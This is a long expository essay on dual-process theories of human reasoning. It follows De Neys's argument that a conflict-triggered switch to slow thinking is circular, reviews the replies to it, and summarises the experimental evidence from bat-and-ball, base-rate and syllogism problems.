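# How two-system models of mind explain the handoff between fast and slow thinking

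## What two-system models claim and what an account of their interaction must explain

Two-system models of the mind, also called dual-process theories, hold that people think in two ways. Fast thinking, also called System 1, Type 1 or intuition, takes little effort. Slow thinking, also called System 2, Type 2 or deliberation, takes effort and draws on working memory, which people use to hold and work on a few items at a time. Researchers have used these models to explain mistakes in logic and arithmetic, judgements about whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and choices between keeping and sharing money.

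On most accounts, the fast system answers most questions and the slow one occasionally takes over. How the takeover works is much less settled. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews the leading explanations and finds none of them adequate.

### Two problems

In the best-known test question in the field, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The task is to find the price of the ball. Most people immediately think of "10 cents", but that is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.00, which is only 90 cents more than the ball. If x is the price of the ball in dollars, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so x = 0.05, or 5 cents.

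Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gave a three-item test that began with this question to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third got nothing right and 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fewer than half had a perfect score. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), a blog post, gives a success rate of 32% for the bat and ball alone. That figure comes from a meta-study by Branas Garza, Lenkei and Kujal (2019), *Cognitive reflection test*, based on 118 studies with 44,558 participants in 21 countries.

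Frederick had several reasons to think that 10 cents comes to mind first even for people who end up answering 5 cents. Ten cents was by far the most common wrong answer. In the margins of the test papers, people had often crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents, but never the other way round. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. And people did far better on a question with the same structure and clumsier numbers: a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel (which costs 12 cents). The arithmetic is no easier, but the numbers don't split as obviously as a dollar and ten cents. All of this evidence is indirect, though, and later experiments that collect people's first answers under time pressure suggest that the truth is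 more complicated.

The other problem, an introductory example from De Neys, involves two trays of marbles. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. A person draws one marble and wins a prize if it is red. The chance of winning is 10% with the small tray and 9% with the large one, yet people often prefer the large tray because nine red marbles look better than one.

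Both are conflict problems, meaning that the tempting answer differs from the one arithmetic supports. Experimenters can remove the conflict by putting 11 red marbles in the large tray instead of nine, so that both the count and the proportion favour it. They can then compare the two versions to separate the effect of the conflict from the effect of doing sums about marbles. The errors are interesting because an educated adult can solve both problems. Frederick contrasts the bat and ball with finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places, where no number comes to mind and a person either works it out (138.43) or gives up.

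The distinction between two kinds of thinking is old, but its modern form dates from the 1970s. In *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, Evans (2008) traces the term "dual process" in the psychology of reasoning to the title of a 1975 paper by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans. They had found that people choosing cards to test a rule tended to pick whichever cards the rule mentioned, and then justified the choice in terms of logic. In that first version, slow thinking mostly rationalised choices made by fast thinking. Steven Sloman argued in 1996 for an associative and a rule-based system working side by side. Keith Stanovich, partly with Richard West, gathered a dozen or so such theories around 2000 under the neutral labels System 1 and System 2. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick applied the scheme to judgements of probability in 2002, and Kahneman's *Thinking,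 Fast and Slow* (2011) introduced it to a general audience.

### Types, systems and styles

Writers on two-system models often conflate three different claims. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) distinguishes them and defends only some of the ideas that have been called dual-process theory.

They argue that the thinking behind "10 cents" differs from the thinking behind "5 cents" in type, not just in how long it lasts or how hard the person tries.

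A stronger claim is that each type has its own system in the mind or brain. Proponents usually add that the fast system is ancient and shared with animals, while the slow one is recent and human. This claim has not held up well. Evans points out that fast, automatic processing includes vision, which is old, as well as parts of language, which are recent. It also includes conditioning, emotional reactions and skills that no longer take effort. These have no common origin and probably no common mechanism. Stanovich came to prefer the plural term "the autonomous set of systems". Slow thinking looks more like a single system, since it seems to depend on one working memory. Evans allows that a sceptic might find nothing firmer in the theory than "one conscious working memory system and everything else".

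The remaining claim concerns styles of thinking, which Evans and Stanovich call modes. One person solves the bat and ball problem by writing out the equation, while another tries a couple of numbers mentally and stops at the first that seems to fit. Both use working memory, so both are thinking slowly, though one is more careful. Styles vary by degree and differ with personality and culture, and questionnaires can measure them. Evans and Stanovich place this continuum within slow thinking, in reply to critics who took it as proof that there are not two types of thinking. Evans also warns that finding two styles of thinking is not evidence for two systems.

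I think of ability and inclination as the useful part of this for the handoff.

Evans distinguishes what people can do from what they are inclined to do, and tests of the two predict reasoning performance separately. For example, someone who can do the arithmetic a problem requires may not attempt it.

Even the claim about types needs to be narrower. Theorists have attached long lists of properties to each type, and Evans and Stanovich separate the few that define a type from the many that tend to accompany it.

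| | Fast (Type 1) | Slow (Type 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Autonomous; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; cognitive decoupling |
| Usual, not defining | Quick, nonconscious, parallel, associative, unrelated to cognitive ability | Slow, conscious, serial, rule-based, related to cognitive ability |
| Usual in laboratory tasks, not defining | Biased answers | Correct answers |

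A process is autonomous if it runs whenever its trigger appears, without direction from higher-level control. In the bat-and-ball problem, 10 cents comes to mind without the reader deciding to think of it. Cognitive decoupling means keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs. To test the answer, a person has to suppose, without believing it, that the ball costs 10 cents, work out that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, and then drop the supposition.

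The sorting matters because of an objection from Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer. They noted that six of the usual contrasts allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, of which only two should occur in nature if a two-type theory is right. Evans and Stanovich reply that no theorist ever predicted that, and that one defining contrast is enough. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it rests the distinction on autonomy, which, unlike speed, is not easy to measure. De Neys also observes that the theory has no threshold, in seconds or in mental load, at which intuition ends and deliberation begins.

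It also follows that the fast system can be right, as when it answers 2 + 2, and that slow thinking can go wrong. De Neys uses the word "system" loosely to mean a kind of processing, so one can speak of a fast and a slow system in his sense without making any claim about the brain. Some psychologists doubt even that there are two kinds of processing. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, see little reason to keep the distinction.

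### Two ways to connect the systems

Theorists have connected the two systems in two main ways. Evans named the more popular arrangement default-interventionist in *On the resolution of conflict in dual process theories of reasoning* (2007). In this serial arrangement, the fast system produces an answer first, and the slow system intervenes only sometimes.

1. The person reads the question, and the fast system produces "10 cents". The slow system has done no work on the problem yet.
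2. If nothing calls in the slow system, the person writes 10 cents and moves on.
3. If something does, the person starts to deliberate with "10 cents" already in mind, checks the difference, gets 90 cents and holds the answer back.
4. The person works out the sum and writes 5 cents.

In a parallel-competitive model, such as Sloman's, both systems start on every problem.

1. The person reads the question, and both systems begin at once.
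2. The fast system produces "10 cents" almost immediately, while the slow one is still at work.
3. The slow system produces "5 cents".
4. The answers disagree, and some rule settles which of them the person writes.

Frederick's crossed-out answers don't decide between the two models. They show that people thought of 10 cents before 5 cents, which both models predict, but not when they began working on 5 cents. Sloman relied instead on cases in which a person feels drawn to two contradictory answers at the same time. Hochman (2024), in *Beyond the Surface*, gives the example of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal. But a serial model can also allow for such cases, because the fast system keeps running after deliberation starts. De Neys says the real difference is whether there is an opening phase without deliberation.

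Evans and Stanovich object to the parallel design for two reasons. If both systems are to contribute to the answer, the fast one must wait for the slow one, and working memory is too limited to use on every question. The serial design avoids both problems but, unlike the parallel design, it needs a switch between the systems.

Hochman describes the fast and slow systems as operating in parallel and competing, but also describes the slow system as monitoring the quality of the fast system's answer, to approve, alter or override it. These two roles are easy to confuse, but the slow system can start competing before the fast system has produced an answer, whereas it needs that answer before it can check it.

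### Four questions about the handoff

A two-system account has to explain what starts deliberation. Sometimes people have no intuition to rely on, as with the square root of 19,163, so they have to work out the answer. In other cases, new information contradicts what they expected. De Neys imagines someone who hears that a new colleague is called Sue, expects a woman, and then learns from an officemate that the colleague is a man. The surprise is enough to prompt some thinking. In the bat-and-ball problem, an answer comes to mind and feels fine, and nobody says it is wrong, so something in their own minds must make some people stop and check.

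An account of the interaction must also explain what the fast system hands to the slow one, which might be the whole problem, a candidate answer, a feeling of doubt, or a selection of the facts. In an early theory of Evans's, fast processes pick out what seems relevant, and slow reasoning works only on that. On this theory, if only "nine red here, one red there" reaches slow reasoning in the tray example, a person can deliberate with great care and still choose the large tray.

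Starting to deliberate doesn't guarantee that a person will give the deliberate answer. People also use slow thinking to find reasons for what they already wanted to say, as Wason and Evans saw in their card experiments. So a model needs a rule for which answer prevails when the two systems disagree, and the rule can't simply be that the slow system is right.

Last, an account must explain what ends deliberation, which De Neys notes has received far less attention than what starts it. Someone who has reached 5 cents could keep checking the answer or wonder whether the question is a trick, but nearly everyone stops at some point. A person who stops too early may still answer 10 cents and now have an argument for it.

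### What makes an answer coherent

An account can answer all four questions and still fail if it assumes what it is meant to explain. De Neys's objections to earlier models can serve as tests of such an account.

An account must not be circular. It would be circular if deliberation started when "10 cents" conflicted with "5 cents", but only deliberation could produce "5 cents". Deliberation would then have to happen before it could start, which is the core of the argument that the slow system cannot start itself. The account must also avoid an infinite regress, where each process that makes the decision needs another process to make a decision for it. Finally, it must not rely on a homunculus, an inner agent who already knows that the ball costs 5 cents and warns the person who is about to write something else.

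The next test is economy. A fast system is useful because it saves time and effort, and that saving is lost if every fast answer has to wait for a slow one. Failing this test is a weaker objection to a model than circularity, because a wasteful mind is implausible but not contradictory. How much waste is too much depends on how much time and effort deliberation takes.

Finally, a complete model has to account for both people who err and people who don't. De Neys grants that one could coherently claim that people switch to slow thinking only when they have no intuition or when somebody tells them to. That would explain everyone who writes 10 cents, but not the third or so who write 5 cents without being prompted.

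## Why the slow system cannot be what decides to start the slow system

If the fast system answers first, something has to start the slow system, and theorists have usually said that a clash between the two systems' answers does this. De Neys argues that this explanation is circular. He traces the circularity to exclusivity, the assumption that in conflict problems one of the competing answers can come only from deliberation. In the marble problem, exclusivity means that "large tray" comes to mind automatically, while "small tray" comes only to people who stop and compare the proportions.

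With its steps written out, the argument is:

1. Deliberation starts when the person detects that the fast answer conflicts with the slow answer.
2. Nobody can detect a conflict between two answers until both exist.
3. Only the slow system can produce the slow answer.
4. So the slow system must produce its answer before the person can detect a conflict.
5. But the slow system doesn't start until the person detects a conflict, so it never starts.

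Someone about to choose the large tray has so far compared nine red marbles with one. They would have to compare 9/100 with 1/10 to discover that the choice conflicts with the arithmetic, and that comparison is the deliberation whose start the theory was supposed to explain.

De Neys needs a conceptual argument because he thinks experiments can never rule out exclusivity. If someone picks the small tray within three seconds, a defender of exclusivity can always reply that three seconds was enough for a little deliberation.

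### Five ways out

In Kahneman's model, as in Stanovich and West's earlier one, the slow system monitors the fast system's answers and steps in when one looks wrong. In the marble problem, the fast system answers "large tray". According to De Neys, the slow system can detect a conflict only if it has the answer "small tray" to compare with this one. If it got that answer by comparing the proportions, deliberation had already begun, so the conflict can't be what started it. If it has the answer without working it out, the model relies on a homunculus, an inner agent whose knowledge is left unexplained.

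A little deliberation might be enough to detect a conflict and trigger more effort. De Neys and Glumicic proposed this in 2008, but De Neys now accepts that it was "patchwork" at best. If a glance at the trays is enough to reveal that 10% beats 9%, then comparing the proportions is easy, everyone should manage it, and the high-effort mode has nothing special to contribute. If a glance isn't enough, the answer "small tray" is still missing, so "large tray" has nothing to conflict with. This is a good objection to a monitor that looks for a rival answer, but a glance could also yield something less than an answer, such as the thought that the trays are very different sizes and a simple count might mislead.

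Evans and Olivier Houdé have each suggested that a third system compares the answers, running automatically and blocking the fast one if it finds a conflict. The comparison then takes little effort, but it still requires two answers, and there is only one until someone works out the proportions. Adding a fourth system to decide when to get the second answer would raise the same question about the fourth system.

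The parallel-competitive model, which Sloman and Seymour Epstein both proposed, needs no switch because the slow system is always working on its own answer. De Neys objects that this wastes effort. When the large tray has 11 red marbles, the slow system works out that 11% beats 10%, but the fast system already favors the large tray. De Neys also shares Evans and Stanovich's worry that the fast answer would have to wait for the slow one, and adds that if it doesn't wait, people can't know whether the slow system would have disagreed. Turning the slow system off when it isn't needed would save effort but require a switch again. Having it do only part of the work leads back to low-effort deliberation.

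De Neys thinks these problems make the parallel model inconsistent, which seems too strong. A person could give whichever answer is ready when the time comes to choose, without knowing whether the other system agrees. But this leaves open how long the person waits before choosing, which is much the same decision as whether to deliberate.

The remaining possibility, which De Neys grants is coherent, is that people have no internal switch at all. This view doesn't depend on an answer that nobody has produced yet, but it doesn't explain why some people pick the small tray unprompted. A defender might say that those people never felt drawn to the large tray, so they had no intuition to keep them from deliberating. That fits badly with the papers on which Frederick found 10 cents crossed out next to 5 cents. The defender might instead say that these people chose the small tray by intuition, but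 that gives up exclusivity.

De Neys concludes that the switch must be part of the fast system, because a switch that relied on deliberation couldn't start deliberation. If conflict between two answers triggers the switch, the fast system must also be able to produce both answers, so that "small tray" comes to mind, perhaps faintly, alongside "large tray". Theorists can therefore keep exclusivity or a reliable internal switch, but not both. De Neys's own model keeps the switch and drops exclusivity, with deliberation starting when competing intuitions are about equally strong.

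### Sensing an error without knowing the answer

The argument is valid, but it assumes that only a conflict with the slow system's answer can trigger deliberation. People often have good reason to doubt an answer without having a better one. Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, ask whether Edinburgh is the capital of Botswana. Someone who has never heard of Gaborone can still be sure that it isn't. If this kind of doubt can start deliberation, the fast system needs only a sign that its answer is probably wrong, and the slow system can still be the only source of the right answer.

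Newman and Thompson say that De Neys's model can't account for certainty that an answer is wrong. De Neys replies that he can treat this as an answer with very little strength, and gives the example of someone who knows that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia but can't remember what is. The example supports his critics more than him, because Sydney comes to mind easily and this person has still ruled it out, without remembering Canberra.

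Frankish (2023) points out in *Toward dual-process theory 3.0* that De Neys's own model also has triggers that involve no rival answer. In that model, deliberation starts when a problem is so unfamiliar that no answer comes to mind, or when only one weak answer does. Some switching could therefore happen even if exclusivity were true. De Neys agrees about problems that bring no answer to mind, and says that exclusivity holds wherever people have had no chance to make the slow answer automatic through practice.

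A wide spread of estimates could also serve as a warning. Someone guessing the length of an unfamiliar river might find anything from 300 to 3,000 miles plausible, which is reason to distrust any single guess. It's less clear that people respond by thinking harder. Lee and Morewedge studied anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. De Neys reports their finding that considering a wider range of values didn't lead to more deliberation, as measured by accuracy. He replies that people may have deliberated but spent the time justifying their first answer, so researchers should also look at response times.

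*Fast and slow language processing* (Ferreira and Huettig, 2023) gives a clearer example from reading, the sentence "Mary believes Tom lied". A reader who reaches "Tom" assumes that Mary believes him, but "lied" doesn't fit that reading, so the reader has to reinterpret the sentence. The failure of the first reading is enough to trigger this, before the reader has built another one to compare it with. Still, "lied" is feedback from outside, much like the officemate's remark that Sue is a man, whereas nothing in the marble problem contradicts someone who picks the large tray.

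For problems without feedback, past experience is a more promising source of doubt, because people can learn to be suspicious of riddles without learning to solve them instantly. In *Switching between system 1 and system 2*, Kołeczek and Sekerdej (2023) doubt that "5 cents" could come to mind automatically, especially if the experimenter changes the numbers and people have to work out the answer afresh. They suggest that "10 cents" competes only with "not 10 cents", or with a sense that the problem calls for algebra.

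Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, describe a model by Falk Lieder and colleagues in which people learn from past results how much effort is worth making in each kind of situation. Someone who has often lost out by trusting a first impression of a probability puzzle will slow down at the next one, whatever its answer. Melnikoff and Bargh see this as a reason to abandon two-system models, because they think the paradox returns when the learning is assigned to either system. They argue that the slow system must already be running if it is to learn when to deliberate, and that the fast system can't learn from what happens after people ignore it in favour of the slow one. But ignoring an answer doesn't shut down the process that produced it, so a fast system that keeps running could still register that deliberation helped.

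Some commentators propose that people deliberate when their thinking stops flowing easily, which psychologists call low fluency. *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking* (Low, Butterfill and Michael, 2023) supports this with an experiment by Ruffman and colleagues. Children watched a character called Ed form a false belief, then bet on which of two slides he would come down. The younger ones bet everything on the wrong slide, although they had looked at the correct one. If the eye movements reflect fast thinking and the bets slow thinking, the children started to deliberate with no sign of uncertainty. Low and colleagues suggest that the invitation to bet interrupted the children, and that this was enough to make them deliberate. But the interruption came from the experimenter, so even a model with no internal switch could allow for it.

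De Neys replies that appealing to low fluency begs the question, because it doesn't explain why thinking should become less fluent when nothing outside the person has gone wrong. His best point is that, in experiments he cites, people who give the tempting answer are nonetheless slower and less confident when a problem contains a conflict than when it doesn't, even with little chance to deliberate. The problem is just as unfamiliar and riddle-like whether the large tray holds nine red marbles or 11, so general wariness can't explain the difference. Fast thinking must be picking up something about the proportions.

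That still falls short of producing the answer "small tray". With 11 red marbles, the count and the proportion both support the large tray, but with nine, only the count does. "Large tray" could therefore come to mind less strongly in the conflict version without any other answer coming to mind. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (2025) offers a related account of how people judge logical arguments, in which an apparent clash between belief and an intuition about logic may be a poor fit among background knowledge and the details of the problem. If so, the fast system would also have information about proportions, but the slow system might still be the only one that can produce the answer "small tray".

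A warning sign such as doubt can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose that 30 problems out of 100 contain a trap, and that a person feels doubt about 60% of those and 20% of the others. If the person deliberates whenever they feel doubt, they will deliberate on 32 problems, 18 with a trap and 14 without. If they chose 32 problems at random, only about 10 would contain a trap. De Neys says that exclusivity rules out a *reliable* switch, but he doesn't say how reliable a switch must be, and he accepts that his own will sometimes miss a conflict or raise a false alarm.

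The circularity argument rules out any trigger that depends on the slow system's answer, but some other triggers are still compatible with exclusivity. The bat-and-ball problem is the hard case for these triggers because "10 cents" comes to mind quickly and feels right, so neither a weak answer nor low fluency can easily explain why some people stop to check it.

### Does the slow system wait its turn?

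Sherman and Klein (2023), in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, object to the default-interventionist frame itself. Only a model in which the slow system waits needs something to start it, and they doubt that a serial model is more efficient than a parallel one. In some models, slow thinking takes priority. In Larry Jacoby's account of recognition memory, for example, people rely on a feeling of familiarity only if they fail to recollect the thing itself. Mário Ferreira and colleagues extended this logic in 2006 to reasoning problems, including ones like the marble problem. On this account, a person tries to compare the proportions and falls back on the number of red marbles if that fails. Sherman and Klein report that models with this structure fit the data better than default-interventionist ones.

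Sherman and Klein also doubt that the fast system could detect conflicts, since behavioural and brain-imaging evidence suggests that monitoring for conflict takes attention and effort. De Neys could say that the fast system has its own routine version of this monitoring. But they worry that if he can always appeal to fast processes that nobody has measured, no result could count against his theory. In their own Quad model, a separate process settles conflicts between an automatic response and an intended one. They test which system this process belongs to instead of assuming an answer. Short deadlines impair it, which suggests that it isn't very efficient.

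However, noticing a conflict is different from settling it, so a fast process could detect conflicts that a slow one settles. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) describes an experiment in which a practised sequence of actions sometimes conflicted with the goal of earning the most reward. The conflict affected people's choices even under severe time limits. A fast, automatic monitor could explain this, although the result doesn't prove that one exists.

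De Neys defends the serial model by arguing that an organism that deliberated constantly, when a quick and accurate answer was often available, would lose out to one that deliberated only when it needed to. That is a good reason to expect a switch in everyday life. It is less persuasive for the marble problem, where deliberating means comparing two fractions and people in a laboratory have little else to do. De Neys adds that the evidence he reviewed doesn't require a parallel model, but he doesn't address the model comparisons that Sherman and Klein cite.

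### Does anyone still assume exclusivity?

Newman and Thompson reply that theorists gave up exclusivity long ago, and that Valerie Thompson's account of the switch doesn't depend on it. In her account, an intuitive answer comes with a feeling of rightness, and people are more likely to deliberate when the feeling is weak. The feeling can be strong for a wrong answer or weak for a correct one. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *A good architecture for fast and slow thinking*, say that exclusivity had disappeared from most theories of reasoning by about two decades earlier. They point out that practice can make even sophisticated reasoning automatic. Some statistics teachers, for example, find the basic rules of probability so obvious that they can no longer sympathise with students who don't.

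De Neys agrees that Stanovich and Evans have dropped exclusivity, but he finds the change only in their 2018 and 2019 papers. In 2000, Stanovich and West expected people of higher cognitive ability to do better on these problems because correct answers took demanding deliberation. As late as 2013, Evans and Stanovich took the harmful effect of mental load as evidence that correct answers needed slow thinking. De Neys says older theories did allow reasoning to become automatic, but mainly in the rare expert. *Metareasoning* (2025), an overview of research on how people monitor their own reasoning, supports his chronology by describing the idea of fast logical intuitions as relatively recent.

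For theorists who no longer assume exclusivity, the circularity argument is mainly a warning not to reintroduce that assumption when they say that a conflict between answers triggers the switch to slow thinking.

### Producing an answer and choosing it

One form of exclusivity could be true even if the fast system produces both answers. In *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, Dewey distinguishes generating an answer from selecting it. Suppose "large tray" and "small tray" both come to mind when someone looks at the marbles. The conflict between them can then start deliberation without circularity. Even so, everyone who goes with their first impression might pick the large tray, and people might settle on the small one only after deliberating.

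Dewey defends a less strict version, because many people who give the correct answer after deliberating had already given it under time pressure. This version classifies answers by how *likely* they are to come from intuition or deliberation. Researchers need some such classification to compare intuition with deliberation. For example, Joshua Greene and colleagues had to sort moral judgements into intuitive and deliberate ones before they could look for the brain activity that accompanied each, and Dewey thinks they sorted them wrongly.

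De Neys replies that he never meant to draw a strict line, and that the fast system can produce the answers theorists credit to deliberation but won't always do so. His reply covers how answers are generated but doesn't address the point about how they are selected. For a conflict between answers to work as a switch, "small tray" has to come to mind strongly enough to compete with "large tray", but nobody has to choose it on the spot. So the switch could still work as De Neys describes even if people never picked the small tray without deliberating.

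## Whether fast thinking already produces the answers credited to slow thinking

De Neys's switch works only if the fast system can produce the right answer to a conflict problem as well as the tempting one. For decades psychologists had little direct evidence on this. They knew that people who solve such problems take longer than people who don't, and that a two-second time limit leads to more mistakes. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) point out that neither finding shows what people thought of first. Someone who takes a long time over the bat and ball problem may have corrected "10 cents", or may have started on the algebra immediately and never thought of 10 cents.

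### Asking for two answers

In 2011 Valerie Thompson and colleagues tested this with a two-response experiment, in which people give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like over a final answer. Participants rarely changed their answers, which suggested that those who ended up right had been right from the start. But nothing stopped them from deliberating before the first answer. Deadlines didn't help much at first, because the problems were so wordy that people needed 12 seconds to give a first answer.

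Bago and De Neys cut the wording down and made it much harder to deliberate early. In their strictest version, a problem goes like this:

1. The person sees four dots in a three-by-three grid for two seconds and has to remember the pattern.
2. Two sentences appear, one after the other. A study contains clowns and accountants, and Person L, who took part in it, is funny.
3. The numbers appear together with the question. There are 5 clowns and 995 accountants, so which is L more likely to be? The person has three seconds to click on an answer.
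4. The person rates their confidence in that answer from 0 to 100.
5. The problem comes back with no time limit, and the person gives a final answer and a second confidence rating.
6. The person picks out the dot pattern from four options. If they get it wrong, the researchers discard the trial.

L is probably an accountant, although the tempting answer is "clown". Accountants outnumber clowns by 199 to 1, so L, who is funny, is more likely to be a clown only if clowns are more than 199 times as likely as accountants to be funny.

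Remembering the dots takes up working memory, which deliberation needs. The three-second limit was based on a separate group of 52 people who only read the problems and clicked on an answer at random. They took 2.9 seconds on average for problems like this one, so the limit left almost no time for anything else.

The four experiments had 419 participants in total. In one, people were only told to be quick. Another used the deadline, another used the dots, and another used both the deadline and the dots. Each person got eight problems about group sizes and eight syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Half of each set were conflict problems. In a conflict syllogism, belief and logic disagree. For example, in "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", the conclusion is believable but doesn't follow from the premises.

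Averaged over the four experiments, the answers to the conflict problems were:

| First answer | Final answer | Group sizes | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The most common pattern was to be wrong both times, as the default-interventionist model predicts. But the usual version of that model also predicts that people who end up right were wrong first, and most had been right the first time. Of the correct final answers, 74.8% for group-size problems and 87.6% for syllogisms followed a correct first answer. The deadline and the dots did not make early correct answers rarer. With both, people were right both times on 33% of the group-size problems and 50% of the syllogisms, compared with 27% and 35% when they were only told to be quick.

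Since there were only two options, some of these early right answers must have been lucky guesses. Bago and De Neys reply that people who were guessing would have done no better on the problems without conflict, where they were right both times in 90% of cases for group sizes and 73% for syllogisms. That shows that people weren't always guessing, but they could have been some of the time. If every wrong first answer to a no-conflict problem was an unlucky guess, lucky guesses would be equally common, at about 8% for group sizes and 23% for syllogisms. On the conflict problems, 33% of first answers were right for group sizes and 46% for syllogisms, so guessing could explain only a small part of the group-size result but up to half of the syllogism result.

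De Neys reports that in two-response experiments with the bat-and-ball problem, moral dilemmas and choices about sharing money, people whose final answer is the one credited to slow thinking have usually given it as their first answer too. For example, most people who end up accepting the sacrifice of one life to save five accepted it in their first answer. Researchers have also fitted computational models to such data to investigate a separate question, whether the first and final answers come from two kinds of processing or from one kind that runs for longer.

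### The cost of limiting deliberation

Another test is to restrict deliberation, which should make right answers rare if they come only from deliberation. Lawson, Larrick and Soll tried this with 1,706 people in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (2020), using classic judgement problems, including some about group sizes. According to De Neys, accuracy fell from about 62% to 52%, so right answers were still more than four-fifths as common.

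Some theorists think that being generous with money takes self-control, and others that people are generous by instinct and selfish on reflection. De Neys cites a 2019 analysis by David Rand in which limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition raised the share of generous choices by an average of 3.1 percentage points. The increase favours the second view, but it is too small to give much support to the idea that selfish choices require deliberation.

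Small effects are ambiguous, though, because a restriction that barely reduces deliberation will barely change the answers. They count against exclusivity, the view that only slow thinking produces these answers, mainly when combined with the two-response experiments, in which the limits were strict and many people still answered correctly. Deliberation still contributes, since a ten-point loss of accuracy is meaningful and the table includes people who corrected themselves.

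### Doubts about the tempting answer

Conflict-detection experiments compare how people who get these problems wrong respond to conflict problems and to matched controls. The control for Person L swaps the numbers to 995 clowns and 5 accountants, so both the stereotype and the numbers favor "clown". Someone who notices only that L is funny should respond the same way to both versions, but people who answer "clown" tend to be slower and less confident when the numbers favor "accountant". For moral dilemmas, the control might ask whether it is acceptable to kill five people to save one, which is wrong whether one counts lives or objects to killing.

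De Neys acknowledges that not every experiment has found this pattern. Bago and De Neys looked for it in people's first answers. On the group-size problems, people who gave the tempting answer both times were about 6 points less confident in their first answer than people who solved the no-conflict version. On the syllogisms, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Response times showed no clear pattern, perhaps because everyone was rushing. Confidence fell much further among people who later changed their answer.

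A loss of confidence is weaker evidence against exclusivity than a right answer, because people can lose confidence without thinking of a rival answer. The two versions of a problem can also differ in ways unrelated to intuition. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* cites the example of problems that ask whether a description or a more detailed version of it is more probable. The options tend to be closer in probability in the conflict versions, which could make people less sure.

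### Logic or surface cues

Bago and De Neys compare a fast right answer to recognising a name on a list when one couldn't have recalled it. People sense that something is wrong with the tempting answer, but probably can't explain why without deliberating. Bago and De Neys don't claim that people do logic at high speed, but recent experiments suggest that even their account may credit the fast system with too much logic.

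Part of the case for logical intuitions comes from experiments in which people aren't supposed to think about logic at all. They rate a conclusion as more believable, more likeable or even physically brighter when it follows from the premises. But an argument can look right without being valid. Take these two:

- If the dog barks, someone is at the door. The dog is barking. So someone is at the door.
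- If the dog barks, someone is at the door. Someone is at the door. So the dog is barking.

The argument "If the dog is barking, it is home. The dog is barking. So the dog is home" is valid. The argument "If the dog is barking, it is home. The dog is home. So the dog is barking" is invalid, because the dog may be home asleep. People tend to accept both, since in each the second premise and the conclusion repeat the two halves of the first premise. They tend to reject versions that break this match, such as one that ends "So the dog is silent". Someone who checks only for a match will therefore seem to have a feel for logic until they meet an invalid argument whose parts match.

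Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, used training to test whether people rely on logical intuitions or matching heuristics. Students judged some arguments by their logic and others only by whether the conclusion was believable. They then took a short lesson on which forms are valid and judged more arguments. If knowledge of logic influences judgements of belief, learning that a form is invalid should also weaken its appeal when students judge believability.

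The first experiment, with 202 students, had limited success in teaching the logic, so the second, with 130, used simpler arguments and let students repeat the lesson up to three times. Three-quarters of them reached 90% on a test. The gap in acceptance between matching and non-matching invalid arguments shrank from 93 percentage points to 21 when students judged by logic, but didn't shrink when they judged by belief. The pattern was weaker in the first experiment, where the gap fell from 81 points to 50 for logic and didn't change reliably for belief.

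This is good evidence that the students' judgements of belief depended little on what they had just learned about validity. Logic may still have had some effect, because in the second experiment validity and matching together shifted those judgements by 72 points, while matching alone shifted them by 55. A short lesson may also not be enough to make a rule automatic.

Veronika Kosourikhina and Simon Handley tested intuitions about validity more directly in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*. They gave students seven seconds to judge arguments made of nonsense words, such as "If it's a yesp, it's a saig; it's a saig; so it's a yesp", so that knowledge of the world couldn't help. In the first experiment, 94 students accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones. In the second, 151 students accepted 63% of the valid arguments and 62% of the invalid ones. Neither difference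 was statistically reliable.

The same students also judged arguments with ordinary content. Conflict usually lowers confidence, but on the invalid arguments the effect was reversed. In the first experiment, confidence averaged 72 out of 100 when an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, which should produce conflict, and 66 when it had an unbelievable one, which shouldn't. Kosourikhina and Handley suggest that the invalid arguments felt valid. If so, the argument about roses involves no conflict, because it seems valid and its conclusion is believable, while an argument of the same form that ends in "humans are flowers" does. When they sorted the problems by how valid they seemed, confidence was lower on those where apparent validity and believability conflicted.

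These results rule out the possibility that people commonly have an intuition that such arguments are invalid. People may still notice when two intuitions conflict, but here neither intuition has to involve logic.

They also weaken the syllogism part of Bago and De Neys's evidence. Half of the conflict syllogisms were valid with an unbelievable conclusion, and half were invalid with a believable one. A person who accepts any argument of roughly the right shape will quickly get the valid ones right and the invalid ones wrong. About a third of the participants did split their answers evenly, showing their most common pattern on only half of the conflict syllogisms, compared with 13% on the problems about group sizes. Either this shortcut or guessing could produce such a split, and neither requires a feel for logic.

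### When people try to ignore the numbers

The group-size problems don't have this weakness, since you can't tell that L is an accountant by matching words. But Ghasemi and colleagues suggest an equally simple cue, picking the group with the bigger number.

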